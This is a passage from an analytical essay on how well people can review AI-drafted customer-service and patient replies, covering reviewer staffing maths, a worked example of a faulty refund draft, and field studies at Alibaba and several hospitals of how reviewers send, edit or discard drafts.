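| 13 | 600 | 77% | 6 seconds |
| 12 | 600 | 83% | 13 seconds |
| 11 | 600 | 91% | 41 seconds |
| 11 | 630 | 95% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 11 | 650 | 98% | 5 minutes 39 seconds |
| 10 | 600 | 100% | No limit |

The customer then waits another minute for the check itself. With eleven reviewers, the total wait is over 100 seconds, more than double Comm100's average response time.

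The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random, that checks vary widely in length, and that customers never give up. *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018), a study of call centres, treats waiting as the joint result of demand, staffing, the system's rules and customers' patience. Some callers hang up, which shortens the queue. A chat queue can therefore look stable because customers are leaving it.

Email is easier to staff than chat because a morning's burst can wait until the afternoon. For email, the shop needs slightly more reviewers than the average hour requires, while for chat it needs enough for the busiest minutes. The email deadline allows a full check of every draft, but at 125 seconds each, checking 600 drafts an hour over an eight-hour day would take 167 hours of reviewers' time, so the shop would have to pay 21 people.

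### The argument that review must become nominal

Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) argues that human review cannot keep up with language models. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal responsibility for what an AI system produces stays with people and companies.
2. A person can scrutinise only a limited number of outputs an hour, and training and tools do not change this much.
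3. Models produce text cheaply and competition pushes companies to use more of it, so output keeps growing past that limit.
4. Review therefore becomes a formality, and the reviewer takes the blame for errors they had no time to find.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, restates the limit as a formula: the number of outputs times the review time per output must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Ten reviewers together have 36,000 seconds an hour. They can spend a minute on each draft if the shop sends them 600 an hour, but only ten seconds on each if it sends 3,600. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails.

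Research by Frakes and Wasserman, which Naito cites, supports the second premise. They studied patent examiners, whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Review time affects the quality of checks on customer emails in the same way, though emails take minutes rather than hours.

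Given the first premise, the conclusion follows only if the company also insists on reviewing every draft. A company can be responsible for a reply that nobody read before it was sent, and it can choose to pay for the mistakes.

The third premise is the weakest for customer service. Naito's main examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and AI lets them submit more. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes cases where the institution controls the volume, such as a hospital's own staff using AI for diagnosis. A shop is somewhere in between, because it can't control how many customers have problems but does choose how many replies a model writes. Among Comm100's clients with chatbots, the share of chats that the bots handled rose from 62.7% in 2023 to 73.8% in 2024. Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors cause great harm and nobody can check the output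 mechanically, whereas a late refund is not a great harm and software can compare an order date with a 30-day limit.

Companies can also slow down, as *The Supervision Paradox* recommends, by setting a fixed limit on each reviewer's daily cases and banning batch approvals. With such a limit, email customers wait somewhat longer. In chat, companies soon have to hand conversations back to employees or close the chat window for part of the day.

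Hiring also works if volume is steady. Naito's objection applies to volume that grows by a percentage every year. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. If a shop's customer numbers have levelled off, twelve reviewers who are enough this year will probably be enough next year.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists some less comfortable options for companies that find oversight too expensive. They can limit or delay their use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

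The shop can also review fewer drafts. If a full check takes 125 seconds, ten reviewers can check 288 of the 600 drafts an hour, and the other 312 go out without human review. Checking all 600 for ten seconds each would occupy fewer than two reviewers, but ten seconds is too short for even one 20-second lookup.

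## Which errors can be seen in seconds

A reviewer can catch some errors within ten seconds, such as a draft that greets Mr Hale as "Mrs Hall", because the correct name is on the screen in the customer's message. But if the draft says "you have 60 days to send it back" and the shop allows only 30, rereading the draft won't reveal the error, because the limit is in a policy that the reviewer hasn't opened.

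### What the reviewer compares the draft with

Unlike a plausibility check, verification requires something to compare the draft with, usually a separate record or policy but sometimes the reviewer's own knowledge. An employee who remembers that the shop ended free delivery in March can reject a promise of free delivery without looking anything up. A manager watching couldn't distinguish this from a plausibility check, because in both cases the reviewer reads for a few seconds and clicks.

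Many people seem to rely on plausibility to spot hallucinations. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and another 5% mentioned intuition and common sense. Participants could only describe the hallucinations they had noticed, so the survey can't show how many well-written ones they missed.

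Quick verification can work well when the reviewer has just seen the evidence. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people an image for six seconds, then a sentence about it, one word at a time. A model had written the sentences, and half contained a hallucination, such as an object that wasn't there or a wrong count. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They had just seen all the evidence, so they had nothing to look up, and they knew a question was coming. A reviewer who opens a draft reply without having seen the customer's order is in a much worse position.

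The table below sorts errors by what reveals them. The times are estimates for a customer message of about 40 words and a draft reply of about 60. Like the earlier estimates for the kettle, they assume the reviewer reads about four words a second and takes 20 seconds for each lookup.

| What exposes the error | Examples | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The draft alone | Garbled sentence, rude tone, two dates that contradict each other | Up to 15 seconds, the time it takes to read |
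| The customer's message | Wrong name, unanswered question | 2 seconds for a name, 25 to read both texts |
| One record | Wrong order date or amount | 20 seconds on top of reading |
| A policy or an expert source | Wrong refund window, unauthorised promise, unsafe advice | 20 seconds on top of reading for a familiar policy page, minutes or longer for an expert source |
| A calculation | Discounted price, deadline in working days | 10 seconds once the reviewer has the figures |
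| A reply the reviewer has to imagine | Missing warning, missing referral | A moment for somebody who knows what belongs there, otherwise up to as long as writing the reply |

A reviewer can read about 20 words in five seconds, enough to catch a wrong name or an opening in the wrong tone or language. In 15 seconds, the reviewer can read the whole draft and notice garbling or contradictions, but has no time to read the customer's message and so can't tell whether the draft answers it. In 60 seconds, the reviewer can read both texts, do one lookup and work out a simple sum, but has no time for a second lookup.

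These times are too short for dense text, even when the error is visible in the text itself. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted errors in hospital reports and asked radiologists to proofread them. Many of the errors were contradictions within the report, such as a finding in the left hand that the conclusion placed in the right. The fastest radiologist took 109 seconds per report and the slowest took 193. On the main test set, individual radiologists found between 36% and 94% of the errors. Other reports are quicker to read. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, the fastest reader in a similar study by Gertz and colleagues needed 25 seconds per report. Senior radiologists in that study found 89% of the planted errors, and less senior ones found 80%.

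### Four errors in a reply about a late parcel

Suppose the shop receives this message: "You split my order into two parcels, and the one with the drill bits is nine days late. I'd like my money back for the bits. The drill arrived, but its battery gets too hot to hold when it charges. Tom Hale."

The model writes this draft: "Dear Mr Hale, I'm sorry that your drill bits haven't arrived. We will refund the £25.00 to your card. If you decide to return the drill too, you have 60 days to send it back for a full refund. To make up for the delay, delivery on all your orders will be free for the next year."

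The two texts total 100 words and take about 25 seconds to read. The draft is polite, uses the right name and grants Mr Hale's request, but it contains four errors.

The reply gives the refund window as 60 days, but the shop allows only 30. Many shops do allow 60 days, so the sentence seems reasonable, and Mr Hale's message contains nothing that would confirm or contradict it. A reviewer who knows where to find the returns policy can catch the error there in about 20 seconds.

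Mr Hale's order record lists the drill bits at £25.00, but he paid £20.00 for them because of a 20% discount on the whole order, shown at the bottom of the record. A reviewer who checks only the listed price will become more confident in the wrong figure. To find the error, the reviewer must also notice the discount and apply it, which takes about 30 seconds in all.

**The promise of free delivery.** The reviewer can't check this sentence against a record, because it describes something the shop would do in the future. They need to know whether they have the authority to promise it. If the shop's compensation policy lists what staff may offer, checking takes another 20 seconds. If the policy doesn't mention free delivery, the reviewer may have to ask a supervisor, who could take hours to answer. A year of free delivery is a lot to give for a late £20 parcel, so the reviewer may at least find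 the promise odd and know what to look up, whereas the £25.00 doesn't look suspicious.

Mr Hale mentioned that the drill's battery gets too hot to hold, and the draft doesn't address this. The omission is more serious than the wrong amount, which costs the shop £5, because an overheating battery could start a fire. Both texts are on the screen, so the reviewer doesn't need to look anything up. But Mr Hale asked only for his money back, so a reviewer who ticks off his requests will find nothing unanswered. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to imagine a better reply, one that tells him to stop charging the battery and says that the shop will pass his report to whoever handles product safety.

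An employee who doesn't know the policies needs 25 seconds to read, 30 to check the amount, and 20 each to check the window and the promise, for a total of 95. Checking the battery takes no extra time if the employee thinks of it. After five seconds, the employee has read as far as the refund and found nothing wrong. After 15, the employee has finished the draft and may wonder about the free delivery. A minute is enough to verify only one of the three claims, so at least two of the four errors reach Mr Hale unless the employee deletes a sentence on suspicion alone.

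### When the reviewer knows the policy by heart

An experienced colleague knows that the limit is 30 days, that only supervisors can offer free delivery, and that staff must report every overheating battery. This colleague can therefore spot the errors about the time limit, delivery and the battery during the 25 seconds it takes to read the reply. Checking the amount takes another 30 seconds, because the colleague must look up what Mr Hale paid in the order record. Finding all four errors therefore takes 55 seconds.

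The expert's advantage depends on the time available. If both reviewers spend 15 seconds on the draft, the expert finds the window and promise errors, while the newcomer verifies nothing. If they have only five seconds, neither finds an error, because the only one in the first 20 words is the amount, which they can't check from the draft alone.

Knowing the particular case can be just as useful. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products that write up medical consultations. Two of them recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call could reject such a note immediately, but the examination would look ordinary to a colleague who didn't know that the consultation was by telephone.

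Experience seems to help. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited notes that a model had drafted for patients leaving an emergency department. An audit of the 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. A single error is little more than an anecdote. Shen and colleagues provide better evidence, with 64 planted errors. Their senior radiologists each found between 72% and 94% of them, the middle grade between 66% and 70%, and the trainees between 36% and 53%. Experience made a large difference even though many of these errors were contradictions that a reader could in principle find without knowing any radiology.

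A reviewer's memory can also be out of date. If the shop cut its limit from 60 days to 30 last Monday, an expert who missed the announcement will recognise "60 days" and approve it, while a newcomer who has to open the policy will see the new limit. Experts therefore need to hear about changes before they review another draft, and their memories are less useful in a shop that changes its offers every week.

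### Errors that leave nothing on the screen

Omissions are harder to find than false statements because nothing in the text points to them. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes this problem in legal documents, where a reviewer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database but has nothing to check when an important precedent is missing. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, and that reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle".

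That is right if the reviewer sees only the draft. In customer service, though, the customer's message is usually on the screen too, and it shows part of what the reply should contain. Mr Hale's message mentions the battery, so a careful reader might notice that the draft doesn't. If the manufacturer had recalled the drill and Mr Hale didn't know, nothing in either text would show that the reply should mention the recall.

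Language models acting as reviewers have great difficulty spotting omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models check lists of acceptable answers containing planted errors. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their detection rate for missing items, minus their false-alarm rate on correct lists, was only nine percentage points, which was not clearly better than zero.

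Fox and colleagues found much the same in medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one error, and measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower than the sound one. Across eight model setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. A guardrail that uses a model to check drafts for errors may therefore miss the battery too.

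There is less evidence on people, and it doesn't show the same gap. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians compare model-written medical summaries with the source documents, mark important omissions and edit the summaries. In the 38 reviews without software assistance, the clinicians found an average of 50% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. They did about equally well on both kinds of error, although marking an omission and editing a sentence are different tasks. A review took 11.4 minutes on average, with the source open throughout.

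In this study, one clinician found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third only 20%. The clinicians, who were also co-authors, disagreed with the answer key too. A model had produced this list of omissions using a reference summary written by a person, and it included only about 15% of the passages that clinicians marked as missing. The 50% average therefore partly measures how closely the clinicians' judgments of what was important matched the model's list.

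A reviewer may also fail to notice an omission because they would have left out the same thing. The audit of emergency discharge notes found omissions in six of the 50 drafts. Of the 36 notes that the six physicians had written themselves for the same cases, 21 left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details weren't critical, which may well be true. But it also suggests that many physicians wouldn't have noticed the omissions when they read the drafts.

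The errors a study can count also depend on what its reviewers can see. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025), Lee, Richards and colleagues at Ohio State University had two physicians assess 201 draft replies to patients. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but the set-up is still instructive. The physicians saw each draft beside the patient's message but had no medical records. They found problems with the information in 89 drafts. At least one physician judged that 58 of these didn't address what the patient needed to know. For example, one draft answered a question about donating a kidney with information about donating blood.

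In 32 of the 89 drafts, at least one physician noted a false claim about how the clinic works. The physicians must have relied on what they knew about clinics, because neither the message nor the draft would expose such a claim. They could not check medication lists or appointments, and assumed that the information the model had used was accurate. They would have missed a wrong appointment date, so the study probably undercounts such errors. The two physicians would have kept at least part of about half the drafts, although 73% of the drafts had at least one shortcoming.

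### The drafts that Stanford's clinicians used

If reviewers find visible errors more easily than hidden ones, the drafts they use should contain fewer visible errors than the drafts they discard, but about as many hidden ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,570 drafts from Stanford's patient portal. Clinicians had used 132 and discarded the other 1,438. A language model then checked every draft against a list of 59 types of error.

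The model flagged 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the discarded drafts (0.69 per draft). The types of error also differed between the two groups.

| Type of error | Frequency in used drafts compared with discarded ones |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answer to the patient's question | 8.0 points lower |
| Lack of empathy | 4.0 points lower |
| Another patient's data or other wrong records | 2.4 points lower |
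| Wrong name in the greeting | 2.3 points lower |
| Failure to direct the patient to more urgent care | 1.1 points higher |
| Advice that departs from clinical guidelines | 0.9 points higher |
| No advice on when to seek further help | 0.4 points higher |
| Failure to mention other possible diagnoses | 0.3 points higher |

The pattern fits the classification well. A clinician can spot a wrong name or an unanswered question by glancing at the patient's message, but has to imagine a different reply to notice that a draft should have sent the patient to hospital. Chen and colleagues at Stanford had expected this result, and they describe the errors that were more common in the drafts clinicians used as subtle ones that might slip through.

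But the increases are tiny, and the study is unclear about whether the percentages refer to drafts or to flagged errors. If they refer to drafts, 1.1% of 132 is 1.45, so one or two messages account for the whole difference in missed urgent care. If they refer to errors, the evidence is even weaker, because the used drafts had only 36 errors. Each error is then 2.8 percentage points, so a single one could produce any of the four increases.

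The labels are also unreliable, since the model and a physician agreed on the exact error types in only half of the 100 drafts both checked. If this model was as poor at finding omissions as the models Fox and colleagues tested, it may have missed many of the errors that matter most here, in both used and discarded drafts.

The lower overall error rate in used drafts is harder to attribute to chance. The 132 used drafts had 36 flagged errors, but would have had about 91 at the rate for discarded drafts. Flagged drafts averaged more than three errors each, so a few bad drafts could shift these totals, but probably not by enough to close the gap. The lower rate doesn't prove that clinicians noticed the errors, because they may have used drafts mainly for simple messages, where a model has fewer chances to make mistakes. The labels also describe the drafts rather than the replies patients received,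 and clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending them.

The discarded drafts are another reason for caution. The model flagged errors in 307 of the 1,570 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the 1,438 discarded drafts had no flagged error. Unless the model missed many errors, clinicians discarded most of these drafts for reasons other than errors, or never considered them.

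## What reviewers do with drafts

Most field studies of reviewers don't show whether anybody read a draft before discarding it. Software can easily log what happened to a draft, but not whether anybody checked it.

A reviewer can send a draft as written, edit it before sending, or discard it. A reviewer who discards a draft may write a new reply or send none. Reviewers can do any of these after a careful check or without checking the draft at all.

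| Outcome | After a check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Sent as written | The reviewer looked up every claim and found them all correct | The reviewer clicked Send |
| Edited | The reviewer corrected the refund window | The reviewer made the greeting friendlier and left the wrong window |
| Discarded | The reviewer found the error and started again | The reviewer always writes her own replies and never read the draft |

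Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, argue that unless a hospital has specified who reviews what, and when, a low edit rate could mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. They recommend auditing samples and recording how long reviews take.

### The Alibaba trial

The largest randomised trial of drafts in customer chat took place at Alibaba from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer-service employees, while another 3,045 worked without it. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. They answered questions about refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform.

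The assistant showed a suggested diagnosis of the customer's problem and a suggested solution in a box that only the employee could see. The employee could send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and revise it, or ignore it.

Ni and colleagues found that employees with access to the suggestions used them in 21.5% of their chats, sending one unedited in 17.1% and editing one in 4.4%. Unedited use was therefore about four times as common as edited use, or about three times as common (21.9% and 7.0%) if each employee's working day counts equally, however busy it was. Unedited use rose steadily over the four weeks, while edited use stayed roughly the same. Employees may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have stopped checking them.

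About 18% of the employees with access never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Both groups seem to have followed a habit rather than judged each suggestion.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether employees were selective by comparing the type of problem in each suggestion, such as a refund or a repair, with the type the employee recorded at the end of the chat. Employees used suggestions in 22.8% of chats when the two matched and in 19.1% when they didn't. Many of the mismatched suggestions may not have been wrong, because the researchers inferred the type from keywords and counted some generic suggestions, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches. The small difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that employees were unselective.

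### The effect of access and the effect of use

Ni and colleagues estimated the assistant's effect in two ways. One estimate, the effect of access, compares all employees who had the assistant with all who didn't, whether or not they used it, and adjusts for both groups' performance in the previous four weeks. Access reduced the time employees took to identify the problem by 7.9% and chat length by 1.1%. It raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points.

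The effect of use is harder to estimate. Simply comparing chats with and without a suggestion would be misleading, because employees chose when to use one, and those with lower ratings used more. Ni and colleagues instead relied on the random assignment. In effect, they divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use

Access raised use from zero to about 23% of chats and raised the average rating by 0.042 points. If the whole improvement came from those chats, their ratings rose by about 0.18 points on average (0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184). The same method gives a 27.6% reduction in the time to identify the problem and a 4.1% reduction in chat length.

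This calculation assumes that access changes nothing for employees who don't use the assistant. Ni and colleagues tested that on employees who had access but never used it, and found no statistically significant effects. The estimated change in their time to identify the problem was close to zero, which supports the assumption. But their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 0.042. The trial is therefore better evidence that the suggestions sped up diagnosis than that they raised customer ratings.

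Access to the assistant had no effect on how often customers came back within three days about the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant gave employees no new solutions to offer, because the company's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same.

Repeat contacts were the trial's closest measure of accuracy, since a large increase in wrong answers would probably have brought some customers back. But the margin of error on the effect of use is about 1.8 percentage points either way, so a modest increase is possible. The three-day limit also excludes many errors. For example, the kettle customer was promised her money within three working days, so she would have no reason to complain until those days had passed.

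When employees used suggestions, customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often gave brief replies such as "okay". This may make chats more convenient, but it gives the employee less information to compare with the next suggestion.

### Worse results for the best-rated employees

The effects differed greatly between employees, which the averages do not show. Ni and colleagues divided employees into five groups by their ratings before the trial.

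| Employees by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 points |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 |

In the highest group, access also raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points, mostly from customers who returned within ten minutes. These employees still had better ratings than the lowest group during the trial, but the gap narrowed as the highest group's ratings fell and the lowest group's rose.

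Ni and colleagues suspect, but don't claim to have proved, that the assistant disrupted how the best-rated employees worked. When these employees used it, they spent an estimated 27% more time in other chats between messages and replied more slowly later in the conversation. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is statistically weak.

They also considered whether these employees had relied too much on bad suggestions. The highest group used fewer suggestions than the lowest, and use dropped by a similar amount in both groups when the problem types didn't match, so indiscriminate use is unlikely. These results don't rule out errors within the right category, such as a refund reply with the wrong deadline. A customer who returns within ten minutes might have received a reply with that kind of error.

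### Faster chats and happier customers

Two other large studies of chat suggestions also found improvements. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 employees who gave technical support to customers of a large software company. The company introduced an assistant, based on a GPT model from OpenAI, that suggested replies during chats. It was introduced in stages rather than by random assignment. The chats lasted 40 minutes on average.

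Employees with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them. New employees improved the most. After two months in the job, those with the assistant did as well as employees with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Customers' messages became more positive, and fewer customers asked for a supervisor.

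Zhang and Narayandas ran a year-long randomised experiment with 138 employees, covering more than 250,000 conversations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, employees with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages. A language model also rated their messages higher for empathy, information and solutions. The mood of customers complaining about a recurring problem, such as repeated delivery failures, barely improved, because better messages couldn't fix the problem.

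If a chatbot had already failed to help and an employee then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. In those conversations, a longer delay improved their mood. A company could use that time to look up information.

Neither study reports how many errors got past reviewers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured speed, the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction, among other things. The resolution rate is the closest to a measure of accuracy, and it may track accuracy well in technical support, because a customer who still can't log in will probably say so. But a customer given the wrong refund deadline has no similar way to discover the mistake. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, a message that warmly promised a refund the customer wasn't entitled to could have scored well for empathy, information and solutions.

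Speed and satisfaction therefore don't show that replies are accurate. A chat also gets shorter when the employee skips a lookup. The kettle customer would probably give five stars to the employee who promised her a full refund, and she would learn about the 30-day limit only after rating the chat. At Alibaba, customers rated only about 15% of chats, and they did so right after the chat ended.

### How clinicians handle drafts to patients

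Clinicians use a minority of the drafts they receive, and they usually edit the ones they use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) studied 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. For each message, staff could click "Start with Draft" or write their own reply, and they chose the draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the model.

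The software drafted a reply to every message, but staff did not respond to 80% of them. Many of those messages, such as a patient's thank-you, may not have needed a response. The 19.4% is presumably a share of the messages that staff answered. If so, only about 4% of all drafts became the start of a reply, but that does not mean somebody reviewed and rejected the other 96%.

Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, 6.8% less than the 355 seconds for other replies. But staff chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages. This saving also excludes the time they spent on drafts they didn't use. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain.

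Clinicians who click "Start with Draft" don't always keep the text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with the final messages at a Dutch hospital. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and began 529 of them, or 58%, from a draft. The final text matched the draft by at least 10% in only 227 replies, a quarter of the total. That cut-off is rough, because the typical reply below it still overlapped with its draft by 58% on another measure of shared words. Some of these replies may therefore have been heavily edited drafts rather than written from scratch.

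One patient at the hospital needed to send in a stool sample after a recent norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician rewrote the reply to say four weeks and to explain what would happen if the result was high. This correction was substantive, but software that recorded only the first click would count the draft as used.

The Dutch hospital's software required clinicians to open a draft before sending it. Those who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last viewing the message and beginning the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started with a blank reply. They then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88. The total times, 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, were not significantly different. Reading the typical 53-word draft once takes about 13 seconds at average speed, so reading could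 account for most of the extra 19 seconds before they began the reply.

Earlier pilots found a similar pattern. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three American pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, by Afshar and colleagues, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. When the team added nurses in a follow-up, use rose to 35.8%.

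In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024), Garcia and colleagues reported that clinicians in the five-week pilot with 20% use felt less burdened and less exhausted, although the time they spent reading, writing and replying didn't change. At the University of California San Diego, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but took no longer to reply. According to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), a draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message, and if none was ready after four minutes, the software showed the message without one. The extra reading time therefore didn't come from waiting for the model.

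Wang and Wang describe a longer pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds a reply. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only three.

Researchers at Dartmouth estimated how much editing such drafts would need. They analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care physicians and built a tool that compares model-written replies with what clinicians wrote, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The drafts were often too long, lacked follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

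The study, which the team presented in July 2026, measured differences between texts. The researchers plan to measure editing time later. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Training models on how individual physicians write reduced the estimated editing by 26%.

### Nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions

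*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at an Indian eye hospital that measured the quality of the final answers, which the field studies mostly did not. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third gave the model instructions for changing its draft. Doctors who didn't know how each answer had been written then rated all 432 for accuracy, completeness and potential for harm.

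Doctors who edited directly changed 34 of 144 drafts (23.6%). Those who gave instructions changed 51 (35.4%), with an average of 2.6 instructions for each.

| Method | Average time per answer | Average time when the doctor changed the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | No draft |
| Editing directly | 28 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Giving instructions | 46 seconds | 85 seconds |

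Direct editing saved time mainly because doctors left most drafts unchanged. When they did change a draft, editing it took about as long as writing an answer themselves. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft. Reading the question and a draft of nearly 60 words takes about 17 seconds, so they had time to read both once and think briefly. That may be enough for a cataract surgeon, who knows the material by heart.

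Of the 142 changes to drafts that Sharma and colleagues counted, 63 removed unnecessary detail, 43 added information and nine improved the wording. Only 27 dealt with incorrect or ambiguous content. For example, one draft told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, but they do use needles for some steps. Another said to fast for six hours before the operation, although two is enough under local anaesthetic.

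Doctors also kept advice they disagreed with, such as a line in one draft about patients being able to wash their hair a week after surgery. The doctor reviewing it would have said two weeks, but kept the line because it was "not completely wrong". This looks the same in the logs as full agreement.

In five cases, the model introduced a new error by not following the doctor's instruction, for instance by deleting the second sentence instead of the third. Doctors could spot and undo these errors because the screen highlighted each change and let them return to an earlier version.

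Raters gave answers based on drafts higher scores for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers the doctors wrote from scratch. They judged 14 of the answers from scratch harmful, compared with seven of those edited directly and five of those changed by instruction. The answers from scratch were also shorter, averaging 90 characters compared with more than 330, which helps explain their lower scores for completeness.

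But these scores don't show how much the doctors' review contributed. Nobody rated the original drafts, and with direct editing, more than three quarters of the answers were the original drafts. If the model's text was better than what a busy doctor types in 52 seconds, the answers would have scored well without review.

### Why chat staff send and clinicians discard

In none of these settings was editing the most common outcome.

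| Setting | Sent as written | Edited | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats at Alibaba | 17% | 4% | 79% |
| Patient messages in Afshar and colleagues' pilot | 3%, including minor edits | About 15% | About 82% |
| Ophthalmologists, editing directly | 76% | 24% | Not an option |
| Ophthalmologists, giving instructions | 65% | 35% | Not an option |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The Alibaba figures count chats, each of which could contain several suggestions. The second row is correct only if both of the pilot's percentages refer to all drafts. Ophthalmologists who disagreed with a whole draft could delete it and start again, which counts as an edit.

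Still, chat staff and clinicians clearly differ. Both leave most drafts unused, but chat staff usually send the ones they use unchanged, while clinicians usually rewrite them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them. If other reviewers also edit mostly for length and wording, reviewers in every setting probably correct errors less often than they edit drafts.

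Higher stakes may well be part of the explanation, since bad medical advice, unlike a wrong shipping fee, can injure a patient. But these studies don't separate the stakes from the kind of question. The ophthalmologists were also giving medical advice, and they left most drafts unchanged. Their questions were common ones that didn't require a patient's record, and no real patient was waiting for the answer.

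The evidence for draft quality is better. In New York, use rose after the health system improved its instructions to the model. The low rates also come mostly from drafts by GPT-4, which is now well out of date. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, the records software used in most of these pilots, averaged 2.95 out of five. Drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and clinicians expected them to need much less editing. Even those models are no longer current, so clinicians would probably use more drafts today. Better drafts could also lead them to send more without editing, as the ophthalmologists did.

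Whether reviewers use a draft may depend as much on how easy it is to check as on its quality. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant for a university's cybersecurity team, whose analysts reused its findings in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. Banstola and colleagues credit this mainly to a format that made the findings easy to verify, including screenshots of each lookup. The same reasoning applies to customer replies, but the rate doesn't carry over because the analysts were writing internal reports and chose when to use the assistant. If a clinician has to open a patient's record to verify a draft, writing two sentences from memory may be quicker.

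The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. Alibaba's employees took six to eight seconds to decide on a suggestion, while the Dutch clinicians took about two and a half minutes over a whole reply. In a survey five months after the trial, 67% of 834 Alibaba employees said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy. In the trial's records, however, use of suggestions fell slightly, by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional open chat. Busy employees may have ignored the suggestions altogether, or misremembered what they did.

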